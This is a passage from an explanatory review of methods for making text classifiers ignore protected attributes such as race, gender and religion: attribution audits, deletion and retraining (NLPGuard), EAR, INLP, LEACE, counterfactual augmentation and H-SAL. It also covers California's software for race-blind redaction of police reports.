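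Prediction sensitivity also has practical limits. The auditor needs access to the model's gradients and needs texts with gender labels to train the probe. A biased probe makes the measure worse. Krishna and colleagues also warn that the value of P is hard to interpret on its own and should be used only to compare models with the same inputs and labels. Because P uses the gradients at the real text, it has the problem that integrated gradients was designed to avoid. In the toy classifier, a comment that scores 0.98 has tiny gradients even though its words matter a great deal.

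### Whether attributions reveal unfair predictions

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested 16 variants of attribution methods on hate speech classifiers. For each text, they recorded the largest attribution given to any word that named a race, gender or religion. They then swapped those words for another group's and measured how much the classifier's confidence in its prediction changed. If attributions reveal unfair predictions, texts with larger attributions should show larger changes.

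Some of the variants differ only in how they combine the hundreds of numbers behind each word. Taking the mean lets positive and negative attributions cancel out, while taking the overall size ignores their signs. These are the correlations for race, for a fine-tuned BERT and for Qwen3-4B, a small language model that classified from a written instruction:

| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
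|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (hide a word and see how the output changes), ignoring signs | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Gradient, overall size | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, overall size | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The best methods were informative for BERT but less so for Qwen3-4B. Both versions of integrated gradients beat KernelSHAP on BERT, which somewhat supports Greco and colleagues' choice. But the mean version was almost useless on Qwen3-4B, so an auditor can't assume a method that works on one model will work on another.

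The results also cast doubt on Greco and colleagues' reason for preferring integrated gradients, which was that deleting the words it ranked highest reduced accuracy more. Wang and colleagues ran similar deletion tests and found no clear link between how well a method did on them and how well it detected unfair predictions. On BERT, the mean version of integrated gradients did much better than the size version in the deletion tests but worse at detecting unfairness. Deletion tests cover every word in a text, including the insults, whereas an audit for unawareness needs accurate scores for the protected words.

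Wang and colleagues tested only whether attribution scores are informative for group words they had already listed. The main reason to use an attribution method is to discover protected words that nobody listed, and their test doesn't show whether one can do that. If the auditor already has a list, swapping the words is more direct and often takes less computation. But the list may not need to be long. When the researchers took attributions only for five pronouns but measured unfairness with 222 words for each gender, detection was about as good as with attributions for the full list. A short list may be enough to flag predictions that are suspect with respect to gender, presumably because pronouns are so common.

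Asking a language model whether a prediction was biased worked less well than using gradients. Qwen3-4B flagged 86 of its own 4,000 predictions as influenced by bias, but swapping the race words changed those 86 less than the others. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, flagged 399 of the same predictions, and swaps changed these by 4.4 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for the rest. Swaps changed the half of the predictions with the largest gradients by 5.0 points on average, compared with 0.1 for the other half.

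However, attributions were unreliable for comparing models. Wang and colleagues took ordinary classifiers and versions modified to reduce bias, and ranked them by the average attribution on group words. No attribution method consistently identified the fairest model. Ranking by the average effect of swaps on a few hundred validation texts worked better, and for the language models, it ranked the candidates perfectly. The researchers suggest that methods for reducing bias also change how attributions behave, so the same score can mean different things before and after. A developer who retrains a classifier to stop it using protected words should therefore check the result with both swaps and a new list of top words.

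## Removing protected words and retraining

After finding the protected words that a classifier relies on, a developer can try to remove that reliance by changing the training data. NLPGuard edits the original training examples that contain those words. The developer then fine-tunes a new classifier on the edited examples and repeats the audit.

### Five ways to edit the training data

Greco and colleagues tested five kinds of edit. Suppose the training data include the comment "My Muslim neighbour is an idiot", with the label "toxic", and the audit has marked "Muslim" as protected. The comment and the replacement words below are invented, but they show what each edit does:

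| Edit | What the new classifier learns from |
|---|---|
| Delete the sentence | Nothing, because the whole comment leaves the training data |
| Delete the word | "My neighbour is an idiot" |
| Replace the word with a near-synonym | "My Islamic neighbour is an idiot" |
| Add copies with several near-synonyms | The original comment and five copies, with "Islamic", "Arab", "Hindu", "Christian" and "Jewish" |
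| Replace the word with a more general one | "My religious person neighbour is an idiot" |

The label stays "toxic" in every version that remains.

The near-synonyms come from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. For each protected word, the software finds the five words with the most similar numbers and picks one at random, or uses all five when it adds copies. These words can differ in meaning, so "Hindu" can count as a near-synonym of "Muslim". The more general words come from WordNet, a database that links specific words to broader ones, such as "dog" to "animal".

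Greco and colleagues took both kinds of replacement from Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma (2019), in *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations*. Badjatiya and colleagues wanted a classifier to judge a generalised sentence without personal details such as religion and gender. They edited any word that a classifier wrongly treated as hateful, including "dirty" and "gotta", while NLPGuard edits only protected words.

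### Results for the toxicity filter

Greco and colleagues applied each edit to the 159,571 Wikipedia comments in the training data and fine-tuned a new BERT on each edited set. They then ran the new filters on the same test comments as before and had GPT-3.5 label each filter's top 400 words.

| Edit | Protected words in the top 400 | Of these, among the original 93 | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
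| None (original filter) | 93 | 93 | 0.815 | 0.986 |
| Delete the sentence | 37 | 16 | 0.816 | 0.981 |
| Delete the word | 40 | 21 | 0.828 | 0.981 |
| Replace with a near-synonym | 56 | 36 | 0.812 | 0.983 |
| Add copies with several near-synonyms | 80 | 50 | 0.783 | 0.981 |
| Replace with a more general word | 51 | 32 | 0.812 | 0.983 |

F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for toxic and harmless comments. AUC is the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC figures are averages over the filter's six labels, including "toxicity", "threat" and "insult".

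Both kinds of deletion removed more than half of the protected words from the list, and F1 went up slightly because the new filters flagged fewer harmless comments. Replacement worked less well, probably because the replacements are often protected words too. For example, "Islamic" and "religious person" both refer to religion, as "Muslim" does.

Adding copies did worst on both counts. It leaves the original comment in place and adds more toxic comments that name other groups. The method added 108,000 comments, about 18 for each of the roughly 6,000 that sentence deletion removed. Presumably many comments contained several protected words, each of which produced five copies.

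Greco and colleagues also give scores for four example comments before and after deletion. The remark about liking a city with many black people fell from 0.53 to 0.00, and the one praising a city where nobody judges you for being gay fell from 0.88 to 0.16. A comment supporting a bill on homosexual marriage fell from 0.62 to 0.00. An abusive comment about a city with "many black people" fell only from 0.99 to 0.98, but its score now came from the swear words and "hate", not from "black". A developer would want these results, but four comments are too few to show how typical they are.

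Deletion worked even better on the company reviews. The researchers collected 439,163 reviews of US employers, of which the original filter flagged 7,224 as toxic. They took the protected words found in their audit of the reviews and deleted them from the Wikipedia training comments. The number of protected words in the top 400 fell from 76 to 16 with sentence deletion and 19 with word deletion. F1 rose by about 0.01 on Wikipedia comments. The reviews had no correct labels, so it is unclear whether the new filters were better or worse at finding toxic reviews.

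### New protected words replace the old ones

After sentence deletion and retraining, 37 protected words remained in the top 400. Only 16 of these were among the 93 found in the first audit, and the other 21 had entered the top 400 since then.

The effect was stronger in the sentiment classifier for posts about India's election:

| Edit | Protected words for negative posts (in the original list) | Protected words for positive posts (in the original list) | F1 |
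|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 11 | 0.96 |
| Delete the sentence | 8 (2) | 5 (1) | 0.96 |
| Delete the word | 16 (2) | 11 (2) | 0.96 |

Word deletion removed 14 of the 16 protected words for negative posts, but 14 others took their place. The total stayed at 16, as if the edit had done nothing, but a check of only the original words would suggest that it had almost solved the problem.

Redundant encoding explains why this can happen. If a negative post mentions both "Muslim" and "mosque", deleting "Muslim" leaves the post in the training data with "mosque" as the next best clue. Sentence deletion removes the whole post, including "mosque", which may be why it left half as many protected words.

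Greco and colleagues may have added to the problem by editing the sentiment data separately for each label. If "Muslim" was on the list for negative posts only, they deleted it from those posts and left it in the others. The new classifier could then still use religion, but in the opposite direction, by learning that "Muslim" is a sign that a post is not negative.

Some words would probably enter or leave the list even without any edits, because training involves chance and the averages for rare words are noisy. Retraining on the unedited comments would show how much the list varies, but for toxicity, Greco and colleagues instead compared their new filters with a published one trained by other developers. Still, chance should add about as many protected words as it removes, so it is unlikely to explain a fall from 93 to 37.

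### Why deleted words still matter

Deletion should have removed all 93 words from the training comments, but 21 of them were still among the 400 words that most influenced the new filter. Their presence is more surprising than that of the new words on the list. A few may have remained because the software looked for exact matches after splitting each comment into tokens.

A more general explanation is that NLPGuard edits only the training data. The comments that the filter has to classify still contain words like "gay" and "Muslim", and BERT already has vectors for those words from pretraining. These vectors are similar to those of related words, possibly including slurs that stayed in the training comments. Fine-tuning the filter to treat a slur as toxic can therefore make it treat "gay" as toxic too, even though "gay" never appeared in the fine-tuning data. The recurrent network that De-Arteaga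 and colleagues trained on scrubbed biographies gave high attention to "she" for a similar reason.

A developer could prevent this by deleting the same words from every new comment before the filter sees it. Garg and colleagues' blindness method works this way, except that it replaces the words with a token instead of deleting them. The filter then can't respond to the listed words, even when they matter.

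### Comparison with two methods that change the model

Greco and colleagues compared word deletion with two methods that don't change the training texts. One, INLP, changes BERT's internal representations so that a simple probe can no longer recover a chosen attribute from them. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) introduced the other, EAR, in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*.

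EAR discourages the classifier from relying heavily on single words. In each of BERT's 12 layers, the new numbers for a word are a weighted mix of the numbers for all the words in the text. Let aᵢⱼ be the weight that word i gives to word j, with the weights for each word adding up to 1. The spread of word i's weights is their entropy,

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ.

In a text of four words, suppose "girl" gives itself a weight of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its entropy is 0.17, and its numbers hardly depend on the rest of the text. If it gives all four words a weight of 0.25, the entropy is 1.39, the highest possible. EAR averages the entropy over the words in each layer and adds a reward for high entropy to the training objective:

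total loss = classification loss − α × (sum of the layers' average entropies).

Training minimizes the total loss, and α controls how much the spread of the weights counts toward it. The idea is that a classifier that has to consider all of "Girl, I adore you" is less likely to flag it because of "girl".

EAR needs no list of identity terms, which is useful because methods that rely on a list can do poorly when terms are missing. Attanasio and colleagues tested EAR on artificial sentences about women, half of them hateful. Among sentences that contained a given term for women, ordinary BERT ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones with an AUC of 0.71, and EAR raised this to 0.80. A rival method that reduces the influence of 24 listed identity terms reached 0.78, but its AUC fell to 0.69, below ordinary BERT, when the researchers removed "woman" and "women" from the list. On a similar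 Italian test, EAR raised the AUC only from 0.47 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

The next table shows the results for the occupation classifiers, which Greco and colleagues trained on biographies. They deleted individual words rather than whole sentences because nearly every biography contains "he" or "she", and deleting sentences would have left almost nothing to train on. The dataset has labels for gender but not for the other protected characteristics, so INLP could remove only gender.

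| Occupation | Protected words: original | Word deletion | EAR | F1: original | Word deletion | EAR | INLP (gender only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 43 | 27 | 27 | 0.939 | 0.930 | 0.932 | 0.762 |
| Attorney | 18 | 8 | 11 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.940 | 0.702 |
| Journalist | 32 | 18 | 21 | 0.886 | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.528 |
| Physician | 24 | 16 | 28 | 0.936 | 0.939 | 0.941 | 0.823 |

Word deletion did at least as well as EAR for every occupation, and EAR left the physician classifier with more protected words than before. That is not very surprising, since EAR discourages reliance on any single word, whether "she" or "hospital", and a developer can't specify which words to avoid. But word deletion also left many protected words behind. Of the 27 protected words in the new nurse classifier's list, 18 were in the original list.

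For gender alone, deletion and INLP each reduced the nurse classifier's protected words from 11 to 2, and EAR reduced them to 4. The other three classifiers started with too few gender words to show which method is better.

INLP's F1 scores were on average 0.22 lower than the original classifiers', which would make it useless for most purposes. However, the comparison may be unfair because the researchers fine-tuned all of BERT for the other two methods but trained only a final layer on top of pretrained BERT for INLP. Some of the loss could come from that difference rather than from removing gender. Training a final layer on pretrained BERT without INLP would have separated the two effects.

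### How far to trust the word counts

All these experiments used the same tools, integrated gradients and GPT-3.5, to choose the words to delete and to evaluate the result. If GPT-3.5 doesn't mark "netball" as protected, NLPGuard won't delete it, and the second audit won't count it either. The retrained classifier could rely on "netball" more than before while its audit score improved.

Wang and colleagues found that attributions are unreliable for comparing ordinary and debiased classifiers, which is another reason for caution. A more convincing test would use a method that had no part in choosing the edits, such as swapping identity terms in new comments or comparing error rates between groups. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), for example, editing software reduced the measured bias in a dataset, but the effect on language models trained with the edited data varied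 considerably between tests of bias.

Deletion also ignores context, which can damage the training data. Deleting "gay" from "That's so gay" leaves "That's so", still labeled "toxic", so the filter learns to associate harmless words with toxicity. Deleting the whole sentence avoids this but removes the insult from the training data. *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT* (2022), which masked the names of targeted communities in its training data, gives a similar example. A classifier can't distinguish a harmless post about getting rid of mosquitoes from a hateful one about getting rid of Jews if the words "mosquitoes" and "Jews" are hidden.

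Greco and colleagues' F1 scores don't show how serious this is. The 6,000 comments removed by sentence deletion were only about 4 per cent of the training data. If such comments are equally rare in the test data, they hardly affect the overall score.

### Identity tokens, swapped copies and a training penalty

Garg and colleagues measured the effect on abuse detection. They trained small neural networks, without BERT, to recognise toxic comments, and compared three ways of making the networks treat identity terms alike.

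The first method was blindness, which replaces identity terms with an IDENTITY token. The second was counterfactual augmentation, which adds copies of the training comments with the identity terms swapped and the labels unchanged. If the data contain "Gay people are disgusting" with the label "toxic", the developer adds "Straight people are disgusting" with the same label.

The third was a training penalty for giving a comment and its counterfactual different scores. Training then minimises the sum, over all comments, of

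J(f(x), y) + λ |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where J is the usual loss for a comment x with the correct label y, and x′ is a copy with the identity terms swapped at random. The function g gives the score before the network converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The ordinary classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. Before conversion to probabilities, these scores are about 3.9 and −3.9, a difference of 7.8. The usual loss for scoring a harmless comment at 0.98 is about 3.9. A penalty with λ = 0.05 adds 0.39 to that loss, while one with λ = 5 adds 39, which makes equal scores far more important than a correct label.

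The table gives the average difference in score when the researchers swapped identity terms in short, harmless comments. They measured it both for the 35 terms used in training and for terms they had held back. The last two columns show how much the share of correctly classified comments differed between groups:

| Method | Score difference, training terms | Score difference, held-back terms | Difference between groups, toxic comments | Difference between groups, harmless comments |
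|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 8.2 points | 8.4 points |
| IDENTITY token | 0.000 | 0.090 | 11.4 points | 3.9 points |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 8.3 points | 6.5 points |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 7.8 points | 5.8 points |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 11.2 points | 4.1 points |

Swapped copies had surprisingly little effect. They increased the average score difference on a separate set of artificial harmless sentences from 0.180 to 0.226. The IDENTITY token and the strong penalty almost eliminated the difference for the terms used in training. The token didn't help with held-back terms and the penalty helped only a little, so both methods depend on a good list of terms.

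The strong penalty also gave more sensible scores than the IDENTITY token. With the penalty, "Some people are gay" and the versions with "straight", "Jewish", "Muslim" and "Christian" scored 0.13 or 0.14, while the token gave the first four 0.61. Identity terms on their own averaged 0.12 with the penalty and 0.54 with the token. With the penalty, the network can keep the terms separate and learn that they are mostly harmless.

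Both the token and the strong penalty made the classifier treat harmless comments about different groups more evenly, but it missed more toxic comments containing identity terms than it did with ordinary training, a net 63 more with the strong penalty. The average difference between groups in the share of toxic comments caught also rose with both methods, from about 8 percentage points to more than 11.

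Overall AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, so it did not reflect any of this. The weak penalty looks like the best compromise because it halved the score difference for training terms and slightly reduced both differences between groups.

### Later attempts with swapped copies

Swapped copies remain popular, partly because a developer can use them with any classifier. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) tried to improve them by swapping several words at once, so that "She is going to church" also produces "He is going to temple". After retraining on comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, the share of texts for which at least one swap changed the label fell from 4.55 to 2.77 per cent, and accuracy fell by about 3 per cent.

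Some of that loss may come from poor swaps. Lohia's lists pair "god" with "devil" and "police" with "civilian", and the method also replaces some influential words with their opposites. "He is a polite white man" can become "She is a rude black woman" while keeping its original label. This teaches the classifier to ignore rudeness as well as race and sex.

*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used a Dutch version of BERT to test four ways of generating the copies. Accuracy rose from 75 per cent to between 77 and 79 per cent, possibly in part because the copies made the training data much larger. The average difference in label after a swap fell from 0.36 to 0.011 or less for short harmless test phrases, but rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32 for toxic ones.

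The researchers found the increase counterintuitive and suggested that unrealistic copies might have caused it. One Dutch idiom for discrediting someone literally means "to make someone black", and a language model changed it to "make someone white", which is meaningless. Another copy had somebody "coming out as old".

A simpler explanation is that the original classifier flagged so many posts that it caught most toxic phrases, whichever group they named. After retraining, the share of offensive posts it caught fell from 91 per cent to about 80 per cent, while the share of acceptable posts it correctly left unflagged rose from 72 per cent to between 81 and 84 per cent. A classifier that flags fewer posts misses some toxic phrases, and it may miss more of them for some groups than for others. Garg and colleagues found a similar trade-off, with fewer false alarms but more missed abuse.

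Developers also use "counterfactual augmentation" to mean a different technique, which can increase reliance on identity terms. People edit a text as little as possible to change its correct label, for example from sexist to harmless. The easiest edit is often to change a gendered word, so the classifier learns to treat gendered words as evidence of sexism.

In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested BERT classifiers trained with such edits on tweets that contained gendered words or identity terms. The share of harmless tweets wrongly flagged rose from 16 to 37 per cent for sexism and from 36 to 43 per cent for hate speech. But the share of abuse missed fell from 64 to 33 per cent for sexism and from 44 to 24 per cent for hate speech. A developer who reads that "counterfactual" training data improved a filter therefore needs to check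 whether the edits kept or changed the labels.

Developers can also keep the protected words and change how much each comment counts during training. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) tested this reweighting on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Reweighting made the classifier rank comments about different groups more fairly, but it widened the gaps between groups in how well the scores matched the actual probability of toxicity. Both fairness methods in the paper also made the classifier confidently wrong about some harmless comments that mentioned identity groups, which ordinary training had not done. The results for small groups are uncertain, since the test data included only 83 comments in the Jewish group.

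## Testing for and removing what the words leave behind

After scrubbing a text or retraining a classifier, a developer still doesn't know whether the remaining words reveal a protected attribute, because they may include revealing words that nobody listed. The usual test is a probe, a second classifier that tries to predict the attribute. If the probe succeeds, the developer can use concept erasure, which leaves the words alone and changes the numbers the model computes from them so that the attribute is harder to recover.

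### What a probe can show

To build a probe, an auditor needs texts by or about people whose group is on record. The auditor trains the probe on some of the texts and measures how often it identifies the group correctly in the rest. All the texts by one person should go into either the training set or the test set, or the probe may learn to recognise individuals instead of groups. The probe's input can be the scrubbed text or the classifier's internal representation of it, which for the standard version of BERT is a list of 768 numbers.

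A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common group. An accuracy of 68 per cent was informative for the scrubbed biographies, which had equal numbers of men and women, but not for the recommendation letters, most of which were about men. AUC avoids this problem because a probe that gives everyone the same score gets 0.5 regardless of group sizes.

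A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the classifier uses it. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, one that rises with the number of medical terms in a biography and one that tracks gender. A classifier that identifies nurses and gives the second number a weight of zero ignores gender, yet a probe could read gender from that number almost perfectly. BERT's pretraining gives it a lot of information that a particular task doesn't need, so a probe will often succeed on its representations. To find out whether the classifier uses the attribute, the auditor has to change the information about it in the representation and see whether the output changes.

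A probe's failure to predict the attribute is also hard to interpret. If no possible probe could do better than guessing, the classifier's output couldn't depend on the attribute either, because the text would contain no information about it. But an auditor can't try every probe. One that only counts words will miss combinations such as "he be late", and a probe can also fail because it had too few training examples.

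### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training makes a probe part of the training process. The model has an encoder, which turns a text into numbers, and two classifiers that use those numbers. One predicts the label that the developer wants, such as whether a tweet is happy. The other, the adversary, predicts the protected attribute. Training repeats three steps:

1. The adversary adjusts its weights to predict the attribute better.
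2. The main classifier adjusts its weights to predict the label better.
3. The encoder adjusts its weights to help the main classifier and hinder the adversary.

In the third step, the encoder tries to minimise

main classifier's loss − λ × adversary's loss.

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls as the adversary's loss rises, and λ sets the size of this effect. If λ is too small, the encoder keeps information about the attribute because it helps predict the label. If λ is too large, the encoder may discard information that the main classifier needs.

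Elazar and Goldberg tested adversarial training on tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). By the end of training, their adversary predicted the sensitive attribute no better than chance. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a new probe on its output. The new probe did substantially better than chance, as it did across several tasks and attributes. The encoder had evidently learned to defeat the adversary it trained against without removing all the information. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that developers shouldn't rely on adversarial training to make a representation independent of a sensitive attribute. At the least, a developer who uses it should judge the result with a fresh probe rather than the adversary's score.

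### Projecting the attribute out

Iterative null-space projection, or INLP, leaves the encoder as it is and edits its output. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced it in *Null It Out* (2020). It starts with a linear probe, which gives each number in the representation a weight and adds up the results. If x is the list of numbers for a text and w is the list of weights, the probe's score is w·x. INLP then removes the part of x that affects this score:

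x′ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For example, if x = (2, 1) and w = (3, 4), the score is 10 and ‖w‖² is 25. The formula subtracts 0.4 × (3, 4) and leaves x′ = (0.8, −0.6), for which the score is exactly 0. Every text now gets the same score, so this probe is useless.

Another linear probe may still work because different combinations of numbers can carry the same information. INLP therefore trains a new probe on the edited representations, projects again, and repeats until a linear probe does no better than guessing. Each round also removes any other information carried by the combination of numbers that the probe used. If a model represents "nurse" and "woman" partly with the same numbers, removing gender will make nurses harder to recognise. This may partly explain why INLP did so badly in Greco and colleagues' comparison.

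LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, needs no repeated training. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced it in 2023. For an attribute with two groups, let δ be the difference between the groups' average representations, x̄ the average over all texts, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. The formula is then

x′ = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − x̄) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ.

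The fraction estimates how far a text's representation lies towards one group, and the formula moves it back by that amount. This gives both groups exactly the same average representation. Of the linear edits that do this, LEACE changes the representations least in average squared distance, so it should do less damage than many rounds of INLP.

When the averages are equal, no linear probe with a convex loss can get a lower loss than one that ignores the text and gives everyone the same probability. This covers logistic regression and the other usual ways of training a linear probe. It holds exactly for the texts the developer used to calculate the averages, and approximately for new ones.

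But a nonlinear probe may still recover the protected attribute perfectly. Suppose two of the numbers in a representation are always +1 or −1. In biographies of women they have the same sign, in biographies of men they have opposite signs, and all four combinations are equally common. Both numbers then average zero for each group, so LEACE has nothing to remove and logistic regression predicts gender no better than chance, but a probe that multiplies the two numbers predicts it correctly every time.

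Even a linear rule can do better than guessing here. A rule that predicts "woman" only when the two numbers add up to more than 1 is right for three of the four combinations, or 75 per cent of the time. LEACE's guarantee concerns a probe's loss, so it doesn't rule out better-than-chance accuracy.

The same gap exists inside a classifier. BERT's layers are nonlinear, so if a developer erases gender from an early layer, later layers may reconstruct it. A developer can instead erase gender from the final representation, just before a linear output layer. Men and women then get the same average score before the classifier converts scores to probabilities, but one group may still pass the threshold more often. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2024), in *Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information*, point out that INLP removes only linear information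 and describe a newer method, IGBP, that uses gradients to remove some nonlinear information too.

### When debiasing makes a classifier worse

Removing an attribute from only some word embeddings can make a classifier more biased than one that uses the original embeddings. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi found this for gender in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019), using the same kind of occupation classifier as *Bias in Bios*. The standard way to debias word embeddings was to find the direction that separates words such as "he" and "she" and remove it from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", but not from words that are gendered by definition.

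Their explanation is that debiased embeddings carry a less noisy gender signal. Before debiasing, "nurse" would shift a biography's average embedding slightly toward female whether the nurse was a man or a woman, which blurs the signal from "he" or "she". After debiasing, only the truly gendered words contribute, so the average indicates the person's gender more clearly. Prost and colleagues got better results by removing the gender direction from every word, including "he" and "she". A classifier that is supposed to ignore gender doesn't need it in those words.

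### When nobody has recorded the attribute

INLP, LEACE and adversarial training all require a group label for each training text. Many developers don't have these labels, and some cannot legally use them. In *What's in a Name?*, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) instead used word embeddings of people's names. Names common among women tend to have similar embeddings, as do names common in one ethnic group.

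During training, Romanov and colleagues' method penalises correlation between the name's embedding and the probability that the classifier gives to the person's true occupation. If surgeons with names like "Mary" get lower probabilities of being surgeons than those with names like "John", the penalty is larger. The method needs names only during training. Two versions tested on online biographies both reduced race and gender bias with almost no loss in overall accuracy. But the penalty is for unequal results, so a classifier can still use gender as long as its success doesn't vary with people's names.

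DAFair, a method by Iskander and colleagues, doesn't need names. It uses pairs of sentences written by ChatGPT, such as "This biography is about a man" and "This biography is about a woman". It measures how similar each training text's representation is to those of both sentences, then converts the two similarities into probabilities. Training adds a penalty when the probabilities are unequal. For example, similarities of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent and a penalty of 0.11. The penalty pushes each biography's representation towards being equally similar to both sentences.

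With BERT, DAFair reduced the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 14.7 to 12.3 points when predicting occupations from biographies, and accuracy fell from 83.4 to 82.3 per cent. When predicting the sentiment of tweets, it reduced the gap between African American and standard American English from 25.3 to 21.7 points, and accuracy fell from 79.2 to 77.2 per cent. These improvements are modest, but DAFair still did better than INLP and similar methods when Iskander and colleagues gave those methods the gender of up to 1,000 people in the biographies. The other methods overtook it only with about 100,000 labels for the biographies and 1,000 for the tweets.

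### Erasing what people say about themselves

In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present a newer method, H-SAL, which uses people's descriptions of themselves to learn what to erase from representations of their writing. They tested it on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, where the classifier had to predict from a question's title and an answer whether users had rated the answer as helpful. The classifier never received the writer's "About Me" text, which might mention a home town, an employer or a degree. H-SAL used that text only to find which parts of an answer's representation were related to its writer.

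The method has three steps:

1. It converts each answer into a list of numbers x, and its writer's profile into another list h.
2. It calculates how every number in x varies with every number in h, and finds the k directions in x that vary most strongly with the profiles.
3. It removes those directions from x, using x′ = (I − UUᵀ)x, where the columns of U are the k directions and I is the identity matrix.

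The last step is the same kind of projection as in INLP, but it removes all k directions at once (50 in the main experiments). Shao and colleagues removed 50 random directions to check that any improvement didn't come simply from deleting information. They also compared H-SAL with SAL, an older method that uses the recorded attribute itself.

They first trained probes to predict five attributes from the profiles, because H-SAL can't work if the profiles reveal nothing. The table shows the results for Stack Overflow, the programming site, averaged over BERT and two larger language models. The gap is the difference between groups in how often the helpfulness classifier is right, or a similar measure of spread when there are five groups:

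| Attribute | Guessing the commonest group | Probe on profiles | Gap, no erasure | Gap, SAL | Gap, H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation (high or low) | 50% | 67.6% | 8.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Engagement (high or low) | 50% | 67.2% | 7.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gender | 50% | 73.8% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Country (five groups) | 35% | 56.5% | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Display name (five groups) | 38% | 31.5% | 4.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

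H-SAL reduced most gaps about as much as SAL did, without using the recorded attributes. Random erasure barely changed the gaps. For country, the gap was still 10.8 after random erasure, compared with 2.0 after H-SAL.

Shao and colleagues grouped similar display names by computer. Their probes identified these groups less accurately than always guessing the largest group would, yet, oddly, H-SAL narrowed the gap between the groups more than SAL did. Accuracy may not capture all the information the probes found, since a probe can recognise small groups better than chance and still make more mistakes than always guessing the largest. It is also possible that H-SAL narrowed the gap by removing something other than the names' influence.

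These probes measured what the profiles reveal, not what remained in the answers after erasure. The study evaluated the erasure by gaps between groups and by accuracy, so it shows that the classifier's results became more equal but doesn't show that the classifier became blind to the protected attribute.

Most of the attributes aren't legally protected. Reputation is a score that users earn when others approve of their posts, and engagement measures how active they are. A website might reasonably want its classifier to ignore both, but fairness through unawareness doesn't require that. Gender is protected, and H-SAL helped least with it. Stack Overflow had almost no gap to remove, and on SuperUser, a site about computers, the gap fell only from 11.6 to 10.4. The researchers inferred gender by matching display names to lists of British baby names, which leaves out anyone who uses a nickname.

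H-SAL can't erase only selected parts of a profile. If someone whose profile mentions a linguistics degree writes expert answers about grammar, the method may remove signs of that expertise. This could explain some of the lost accuracy. In the country test on the mathematics site, accuracy fell from 61.0 to 57.1 per cent. Half the answers were helpful, so guessing would get 50 per cent, and H-SAL removed about a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

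### Race-blind charging in California

The largest practical test of blindness in text involves human readers. In California, software removes signs of race from police reports before a prosecutor decides whether to charge the suspect. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) described an early version that they tried in 2019 and 2020 in the district attorney's office of a large US county. It removed mentions of race, some physical descriptions, locations and people's names. It also removed police officers' names, since a prosecutor might remember where an officer works.

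The software replaced each item with a label such as "Victim 1" so the prosecutor could still follow who did what. It used lists, rules and a program that recognises names, and could remove "Black" from "Black male" without touching "black jacket". It left gender in place because gender can affect a charging decision, for example by suggesting whether a fight was one-sided. On 30 reports that a researcher had also edited by hand, it found 97 per cent of what it should have removed, and 93 per cent of its removals were correct.

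Chohlas-Wood and colleagues then tested how well a model could still predict whether a case involved a Black suspect, using about 400 cases. With the full report, including names and locations but not the recorded race, the model had an AUC of 0.92. The AUC was 0.75 with the redacted report and 0.63 with only the alleged crime. The last figure is a sensible baseline because a prosecutor has to know what the suspect is accused of. With the redacted reports, the model was correct in about 67 per cent of cases, compared with 61 per cent for always giving the more common answer.

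A member of the research team did worse than the model on the redacted reports, with an AUC of 0.65 when judging single cases and 0.70 when choosing between two. If the researchers had relied only on this reader, they would have concluded that the redaction was close to the practical limit. An experienced prosecutor might notice clues that this reader missed.

A 2022 California law made race-blind charging compulsory from January 2025. The rules, as set out in the Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026), require prosecutors to redact direct signs of the race of suspects, victims and witnesses from at least the narrative part of the police report. A prosecutor who doesn't know the redacted facts then decides whether the case should lead to a charge. A second review uses the full report and all the other evidence, and if the decision changes, the prosecutor must record why.

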